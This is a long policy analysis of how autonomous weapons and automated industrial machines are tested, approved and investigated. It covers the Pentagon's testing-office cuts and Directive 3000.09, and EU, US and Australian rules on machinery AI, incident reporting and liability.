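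Fielding a weapon before full operational testing can be right. Suppose a new drone would save ten soldiers' lives a month, and a full test would delay it by six months. Skipping the test saves 60 lives if the drone works. If there is a one-in-four chance of a hidden defect that would kill 100 people before anyone fixed it, skipping the test leads to 25 deaths on average, so fielding the drone early is better. If the chance is three in four, the average rises to 75 deaths, and it is better to test first. In peacetime a delay leads to few deaths, so even a small chance of such a defect can justify waiting.

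The argument therefore depends on how likely defects are, which operational tests measure. It also assumes that testing slows programmes down, whereas GAO had earlier advised bringing testers in sooner, partly because problems found late cause delays. The services do test their own weapons, and DOT&E's work overlaps with theirs. Some of that overlap is deliberate, because Congress wanted a second opinion from people who don't depend on the programme's success.

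The Pentagon has published little analysis to support its position. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth which studies had informed the order and who had calculated the savings. Congress had also told DOT&E to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the office had not done so by May 2026. A separate law for fiscal year 2026 requires the defense secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its duties. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the administration's next budget request nevertheless proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

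### The test reports leave the public website

DOT&E must report to Congress every year, and for decades the public could read an unclassified version. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report*, dated March 2026, describes the office's mission as ensuring adequate testing and providing "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations". On 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of these reports from its website, according to POGO, which has posted copies. The removal became widely known in August.

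Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, says that Henninger ordered the test reports removed from public access and that they are now on a network open only to holders of a military access card. The stated concern was that other countries could use AI to infer American vulnerabilities from them. The reports were unclassified but described shortcomings in weapons' performance and ease of maintenance.

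The concern has some merit, since a model could read 25 years of reports in minutes and pick out, for example, every mention of a radar's trouble with a certain kind of interference. But this is a better reason to withhold future reports than old ones. Any serious intelligence service could have downloaded the old ones years ago, and POGO's copies are still public.

Warren and Norcross argue that the removal defies the intent of Congress. The law they cite requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version of the report that needs no distribution controls. The text quoted in their letter does not mention a website, but Congress could publish that version itself. The next annual report would normally come out in early 2027.

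Outsiders lose a source that, unlike leaks and company announcements, described both good and bad results for many weapons every year. DOT&E, the office that wrote the reports, was not selling any of those weapons.

### Three of ten posts for responsible AI

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has a Responsible AI Division, whose tasks include assessing, testing and monitoring AI systems so that people can trust them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, found that the Pentagon faced staffing and coordination problems in this work.

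*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. According to the auditors' findings in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a 2023 memo had authorised the ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. The auditors also found that by April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

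The department's council for coordinating this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The council has since resumed meeting but has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. The gap began before the Trump administration took office, so the change of government can't fully explain the neglect of this work.

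GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, asking each about one use of AI. Nine had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to do so. The Marine Corps said that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that it had too little information about the data and algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models. The survey covered only ten of the department's 378 reported uses of AI, and GAO cautions that the results can't be generalised.

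The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. The division's seven vacancies matter because the services are supposed to get guidance and tools from this policy office, and the January 2026 AI strategy pushes them to adopt AI faster. The vacancies do not show that any weapon went untested, because the division does not approve weapons and each service is responsible for testing its own.

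### Which weapons need senior approval

Directive 3000.09 is the main policy on when the US military may develop and field a weapon that chooses its own targets. By the Department of Defense's definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from a person. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may steer itself to them and time its own attack.

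Autonomous weapons normally need approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, approval must come from the under secretary for acquisition instead of the under secretary for research, along with the other two officials. At both stages, they must check, among other things, that people can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that the design limits the consequences of failure, and that a legal review is complete. Before fielding, they must also confirm that testing has assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action.

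Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. The exemptions also cover operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base, a crewed ship or vehicle, or a deployed drone by attacking incoming missiles and other equipment. This defensive exemption is reasonable because the crew of a ship under attack by a dozen missiles has no time to select each one as a target.

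Applied to the kinds of system in earlier sections, the rules work out roughly as follows:

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drone boat, such as the GARCs in the 2025 trials | No, it excludes unarmed platforms | No |
| Software that only proposes targets to people, such as Maven | Probably not, since it is not itself a weapon system | No |
| Strike drone that attacks only targets an operator has selected | Yes | No |
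| Supervised air defence of a base or crewed ship, such as Patriot or Aegis | Yes | Probably not |
| Armed drone or boat that selects its own targets to attack | Yes | Yes, twice |

The reported failures are therefore mostly in areas that the senior review does not cover. The review was written to address machines that attack the wrong target on their own. The drone boat in the towing accident was unarmed, people fired the missiles at the Tornado and the F/A-18s after looking at a screen, and the school in Minab was on a target list because of an old database entry. Approval by three senior officials would not have been the missing check in any of these cases, though the review may have stopped or improved weapons that the public has never heard of.

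### Testing, waivers and gaps in the directive

The testing rules apply more widely than the senior review. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through verification, validation and realistic operational tests against an enemy who adapts. This applies whichever procurement route they take and whether or not they are on DOT&E's list. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when parts work together. Controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show the system's status. The status requirement might have helped the towboat crews in California if it had covered unarmed boats.

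After a weapon's first operational test, the directive requires developers to retest changes to make sure that critical safety features still work. If an update gives the system a new operating state, such as a new mode, that state needs its own tests. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its target types, algorithms or expected countermeasures change substantially. The directive does not define "substantially", so a series of small updates could add up to a different weapon without triggering a new review.

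Some of these duties depend on DOT&E. It decides what data to collect after the first operational test and which further tests a new operating state needs. It also approves test plans for major programmes and others on its list. A fast-tracked autonomous weapon that is not on the list must still be tested, but the service that wants it plans the test and judges the results. The directive's requirements have not changed since the cuts, but fewer people outside the services are available to check that the services meet them.

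Any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not extend to the separate testing rules, but it may weaken them in practice, because the review is partly meant to confirm that the testing has happened. The directive doesn't define urgency, set an expiry date for waivers or require the Pentagon to announce them.

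The directive also sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of tests. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence", which officials can interpret as 30 clean runs or 3,000. The directive could easily require each programme to state its own target in advance, though a single number for every weapon would make little sense. It also does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Liang notes that its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lacked a clear definition.

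Outsiders can't easily tell how the Pentagon's review of lethal autonomous weapons works in practice, including whether it has ever rejected a design. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 and required a review of the directive every year.

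The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised directive by early December, three months after it was due. It could have issued one internally, but it released the 2023 version to the public, so a delay seems more likely.

Trump gave few instructions about what the update should contain. It must ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and fit the memorandum's general policy, which criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for AI that is deployed rapidly but is also reliable, robust and controllable. The memorandum defines robust systems as ones that keep performing even outside their intended operating conditions. Most of the machines in earlier sections could not meet that standard. A revision could therefore loosen the review, tighten the testing, or do both.

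One provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system on which troops depend without the government's knowledge and approval. Unlike Waymo, a weapons maker could not update its whole fleet on its own. This protects troops from bad updates and from suppliers blocking a system's use, but it may slow urgent fixes.

The memorandum also ordered officials to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, by 3 October. Two other officials review the methods before publication, which is required only "where appropriate". If the methods stay secret, companies that want to design systems to meet them may still have access, but independent researchers won't be able to point out gaps in them.

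In January Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang takes this to imply that the Pentagon would reassess earlier restraints. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for organising a new command for autonomous warfare, two months after Hegseth proposed it. The new command may be ready before the rules are. Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions need an update rather than an overhaul, since people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The definitions seem a sensible place to start, because they determine which weapons get a senior review.

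### Proposals in Congress

The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress because it is internal policy. On 8 June 2026, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill that would put much of the directive into law. Two days later, the Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee included largely the same language in its draft of the annual defence bill.

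The draft, as Liang describes it, would make the existing review process a legal requirement and set criteria for verification, validation and testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The military would keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also forbid the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It still urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

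The records and the repository may be the most useful parts. If the rule covers systems like Maven, investigators could use a log of why the software proposed a target to answer open questions about Minab. A repository of near misses would fill the largest gap in the public incident databases for people with access to it. If the entries are classified, the services could learn from each other's failures, but the public could not.

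Manual control is harder to guarantee, because no operator can take over a weapon whose link is jammed. A strict rule would prohibit using these weapons where links are jammed, which is where commanders most want them. A looser rule that only required a weapon to break off its attack when it loses its link would add little to the current directive.

The draft would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against adaptive enemies and are robust enough to minimise failures. This is a large new task for an office with about a third of its former posts. Without enough staff, the main effect could be to give the office more programmes than it has time to examine.

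The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the details to the department. A law is slower to change than a directive, so it would make it harder for officials to quietly drop a safeguard, but it could also leave definitions outdated as the technology develops. In the summer, it was unclear whether the final bill would include the Senate's language.

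### Did the cuts cause any of the failures?

The audits show that DOT&E became less able to catch faults, but they don't show that any particular failure followed. Defense News likewise notes that the June audit found a risk but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem.

Many of the best-known failures happened too early for the cuts to have caused them. The Patriot shootdowns happened in 2003, 20 years after DOT&E was created. Ukraine's security service stopped using the Altius in 2024, and the USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets that December. The drone boats stopped in the water in May 2025, the month of Hegseth's order but before the first layoff notices went out in June. DOT&E did not prevent these failures even at full strength, though it may have had no role in some of these cases.

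The towing accident of June 2025 and the collision in July happened within about two months of the order, while the office was losing staff. But the boats, their software and the trial plans probably mostly predated the order, and the published accounts do not mention DOT&E. The Altius crashes in Florida and the loss of General Atomics' YFQ-42A happened later, during test flights, so in those cases testing found a problem. The false database entry behind the Minab strike was years old, and the staff cuts reportedly blamed for part of that failure affected teams that work to prevent civilian harm.

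If the cuts cause failures, most would show up later. A weapon whose test plan nobody read closely in 2025 might not reach troops until 2027, or see combat for years after that. By then, investigators may struggle to determine what a better test would have found. The lack of a confirmed case after one year is therefore only weak evidence that the cuts were harmless.

A better check would compare the serious defects that users later find in programmes that left DOT&E's list with those they find in programmes that stayed. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that DOT&E dropped the safer programmes first, which would make the cuts look harmless. It would also need records of failures in service and the results of earlier tests. The Senate's proposed repository could supply the failure records if it becomes law, but the test results are now on a network that most outside researchers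 can't access.

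## Legal duties to test, report and investigate in industry and the military

The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own policy on autonomous weapons, while companies that make or use industrial machines have duties under public law that regulators and courts can enforce. The European Union has some of the most detailed law on machines that learn, but most of it did not yet apply in early December 2026.

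### Machine learning in European machinery

The main text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers factory robots and driverless mine trucks. It doesn't cover weapons, machinery built specially for military or police use, seagoing vessels, or vehicles that come under the EU's rules for road vehicles. An armed naval drone boat would probably fall under the first three exclusions.

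The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories that need an outside assessment by a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. Two of the categories concern safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The makers of most machines assess their own products and declare that they meet the regulation's safety requirements.

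A safety function is one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Whether a model needs an outside assessment therefore depends on what it does. Suppose a driverless forklift uses one model to pick the quickest route and another to recognise people and apply the brakes. The braking model performs a safety function, while the route model probably doesn't. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before the machine is sold.

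Other requirements apply to all machines, and several address the restarts that have endangered people in mines and factories. The European Union requires that losing or regaining a communication link not create a hazard. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if this endangers nobody. The operator of a machine such as a palletiser must be able to make sure from the controls that no one is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent the machine from starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must warn people before it starts and give them time to get out.

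Driverless mobile machines must stay inside a protected enclosure, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both. Any remote supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing. The small camera views that the trainee at Wilpinjong relied on would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on their safety decisions, and manufacturers must ensure that the data is kept for a year. Logs of safety software versions must be kept for five years. Both records serve only to show a national authority, at its request, that the machine meets the rules. The regulation gives injured workers no right to see them.

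The outside assessment would not have covered most of the failures in this field. The mine trucks that restarted after a lost link, for example, were following ordinary programmed logic, so a maker selling such a truck in the EU could generally still do the assessment itself. The truck would have to meet the requirement on lost links, but no independent body would have to check this before the sale.

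### The AI Act's duties, postponed to 2028

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets extra duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including many that act as safety components in products. The duties cover areas such as training data quality, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale. For AI in products, they were due to apply from August 2027.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 August 2028. It also stopped the high-risk duties from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules the Commission makes under powers granted by a law. These requirements must apply by the same date.

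The European Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says the machinery change is meant to remove overlapping requirements while keeping an equivalent level of safety. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German body that works on workplace safety standards, notes that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

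The delay is also due to late technical standards. A company that follows a "harmonised standard", one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines for the AI standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

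Trade unions object to the machinery change. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the change leaves AI safeguards for machinery unsettled until 2028, and that standards can't create a protection the law doesn't guarantee.

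They are right about standards, but the change removed no protection already in force. Other products also have to wait until August 2028. From January, a new forklift with self-evolving behaviour would have to record its safety decisions, although the driver could not demand the record. The larger danger is that the delegated acts will come late or omit something. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, likewise concludes that the effect will depend on what those acts contain.

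### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report any "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to serious harm. Because the rule covers incidents as well as malfunctions, a company could not avoid reporting an injury by showing that its system had operated as designed. But the rule requires actual harm, so it would not cover a truck that just misses two workers.

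Incidents must be reported under the EU AI Act within two to 15 days, depending on their type, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The authority that receives the report then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the European Commission immediately, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 30* by the law firm Freshfields. The Commission has announced draft guidance and a reporting template (*AI Act*, 2025).

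Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, formally began to apply in August 2026. The rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products, so the duty seems to cover nobody yet. For machinery, the duty will depend on the delegated acts, which must reflect Article 73.

Until then, the Machinery Regulation imposes a narrower duty. A maker that has reason to believe a machine doesn't comply with the Regulation must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must immediately tell the national authorities if it is dangerous. An accident alone doesn't trigger this duty if the maker believes the machine complies. Governments must also send the Commission data on accidents and serious close calls every five years, to help it decide which categories of machine need stricter assessment.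 This data is useful for spotting trends, but it arrives far too late to warn other factories.

### Liability for software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation after harm. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes it as adapting liability to products with digital features. The directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim against a software maker without proving negligence. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect.

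The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to the law-firm publication Product Law Perspective (2026). An update in 2027 could therefore bring a robot sold in 2025 under the new rules.

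Liability gives a company a reason to keep good test records, since it may need them in court, but doesn't oblige it to run any particular test or report a near miss. Liability could also make lawyers wary of letting engineers record near misses.

### American factories

In the United States, an employer must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and a work-related amputation, loss of an eye or in-patient hospital admission within 24 hours. If a robot crushes a worker who dies in hospital four days later, the employer must report both the admission and the death. The employer does not have to report a near miss in which the worker escapes unhurt.

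OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guards and on locking off power during maintenance, and on the "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. These rules cover many of the hazards that have killed people around robots. They are less useful for questions such as how a control system should behave when a lost connection is restored.

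Voluntary standards fill some of this gap. The best known is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. It has one part for robot makers and another for companies that install robots and build the surrounding cell. Buyers can require compliance in a contract, and OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard was well known. But no federal inspector has to check a robot cell against ISO 10218 before a factory switches it on.

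### Australian mines

Western Australia's mining regulator published a code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, in 2015. It advises mine operators to assess the risks before they introduce autonomous machines, control access to the areas where the machines work, manage changes, train staff and plan for emergencies. A court can consider whether a company followed such a code when judging whether it took reasonable precautions, but departing from the code is not an offence in itself.

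The code already existed when two operators nearly went under a truck in December 2019, so good guidance was evidently not enough. General work-safety law imposes firmer duties. A mine operator must notify the regulator immediately of a death, a serious injury or a dangerous incident, and must normally leave the site undisturbed until an inspector has dealt with it. Outsiders know about near misses with driverless trucks mainly because mine operators must report dangerous incidents.

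### Weapons and Article 36

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a company runs them. Because of the word "exclusively", if a company sells the same navigation software to a navy and a port operator, the port's version can still come under the Act. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, notes that national security is difficult to separate from ordinary public security.

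Recital 24 of the European Union's AI Act justifies excluding military AI partly on the grounds that public international law governs defence. The most relevant rule in that law is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

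Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For an autonomous weapon, answering the last question requires test results. A lawyer can't judge whether a drone distinguishes a tank from a tractor without knowing how often it confuses them in different weather and under different kinds of jamming.

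An Article 36 review checks whether a weapon's use would be lawful and is not a general test of reliability. A drone that loses its link and falls in an empty field may still be lawful. The review also covers the weapon's expected use rather than each attack. The missile that hit the school in Minab could easily have passed this review, because the error was in the target data. It is debatable whether software that proposes targets counts as a "means or method of warfare". If it doesn't, Article 36 doesn't require a review.

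More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Germany, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, so it bound none of the three main parties to the 2026 war. The United States still reviews its weapons under its own policy, including Directive 3000.09.

Even for the parties, Article 36 sets no review procedure, creates no outside body to check the result, and doesn't require states to publish it. A state can therefore meet its obligation with a thorough review or a cursory one, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

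### Why the reviews stay secret, and what could be published

Governments have good reasons for keeping much of this secret. A review may describe the range at which a sensor fails or the kind of jamming that cuts a communications link, and an enemy could use either. It may also contain a supplier's trade secrets or confidential legal advice. Officials may write more frankly if they don't expect their words to be published.

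These are reasons to withhold some details, not everything. A summary could name the kind of failure, the check that missed it and the type of repair, while omitting frequencies, ranges and software settings. Britain did roughly this after the Tornado shootdown, disclosing that the Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad but not what the rules were. Mining regulators similarly protect companies by leaving out their names.

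Even a summary without technical details would help an enemy if it disclosed an unrepaired flaw, such as identification equipment that fails several times a day across a fleet. Delaying publication until the repair would remove most of that risk, provided that somebody outside the programme can enforce a deadline. Without one, an embarrassing summary could be withheld indefinitely. The case for secrecy is also weaker when the enemy already knows about the flaw, as Russian jamming crews presumably did when Western drones stopped responding.

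### Weapons, mines, factories and robotaxis compared

The rules vary by country, so this table uses American examples except for mines, where Western Australia has the fuller record.

| Sector | Who approves before use | Who must report a failure | Who investigates | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The armed service, plus senior officials for some autonomous weapons | Service members, to their superiors | Usually the services themselves | Whatever the military releases, often redacted |
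| Mines | The mine operator, after its own risk assessment | The mine operator, including for dangerous events that hurt nobody | The operator and the state regulator | Short bulletins, usually without the mine's name |
| Factories | The employer | The employer, for deaths and severe injuries | OSHA, though it doesn't inspect after every report | Brief case summaries and injury data |
| Robotaxis | The company, though some states require a permit | The company, for certain crashes | NHTSA, and the NTSB if it chooses | Crash data, recall reports and NTSB findings |

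In all four sectors, the organisation that wants to use the machine largely decides whether it is ready. State permits for robotaxis and Europe's outside assessment of safety functions based on machine learning are partial exceptions. The Pentagon's senior reviewers are senior to the programme seeking the weapon, but they work for the same department.

Only the mines have a broad duty to report near misses to an outside regulator. The federal crash-reporting order doesn't cover a robotaxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, and OSHA's rule doesn't cover a robot that starts while a person is inside its cage but doesn't hit them. Extending OSHA's rule to every unexpected movement would give inspectors more reports than they could handle. A narrower duty to report unexpected movement while someone is within reach would cover the pattern behind many of the deaths. British Columbia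 already requires more than this of its mines.

OSHA's rule also places the duty on the employer without requiring it to tell the robot's maker or other owners about a fault. The employer may own one robot of a model that has sold a thousand. Under a recall system like the one for robotaxis, one failure can lead to repairs across the fleet, though Waymo's school-bus recall shows that the repair may not fully fix the problem.

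An OSHA inspector mainly looks for breaches of workplace-safety law, so a case can end with a finding about a missing lock without anyone examining the robot's restart logic. The NTSB looks for causes whether or not anyone broke a rule. Military inquiries can examine causes in depth, but the service that operated the system often chooses the investigator. An NTSB-style body with security-cleared staff could investigate serious military failures and publish only a summary, but the services would probably resist giving it the classified records it would need.

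### The argument that rules slow safer machines

Machinery makers argue that heavy regulation delays technology that would prevent accidents. In plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, Hartmut Rauen of VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, blamed the AI Act for uncertainty and slow adoption of industrial AI, and warned of double regulation. The Digital Omnibus gave the industry much of what it wanted.

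In the *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry associations warned that people might interpret and apply the new machinery requirements differently. According to ETUC, the European trade union confederation, the associations wanted to delay outside assessment of machinery AI until at least 24 months after the Commission finished the relevant part of its guide. ETUC objected that nobody knew when the guide would be ready, and that notified bodies can qualify for the work without harmonised standards by showing that their staff and procedures match the current state of the technology. The July amendments left both the assessment and the January start date in place.

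Delaying the use of a machine that is safer than what it replaces prolongs the greater risk. Rio Tinto's sites with driverless trucks had about 2.5 fewer collision near misses per million truck hours than its other sites. If automation explains the whole difference, holding back 100 trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year would mean about 1.5 extra near misses a year. A mining company would have reason to resent waiting a year for a certificate that does not improve safety.

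This is an argument against slow approvals, particularly where the standards for them don't yet exist. It is a weak argument against reporting, because a company can keep its trucks running while it files a report. It is also weak against requirements that address a known hazard. Machines at several mines and factories have restarted while someone was close by, and a maker that designs its machines to prevent this from the start may lose less time than one that has to change a fleet after an accident.
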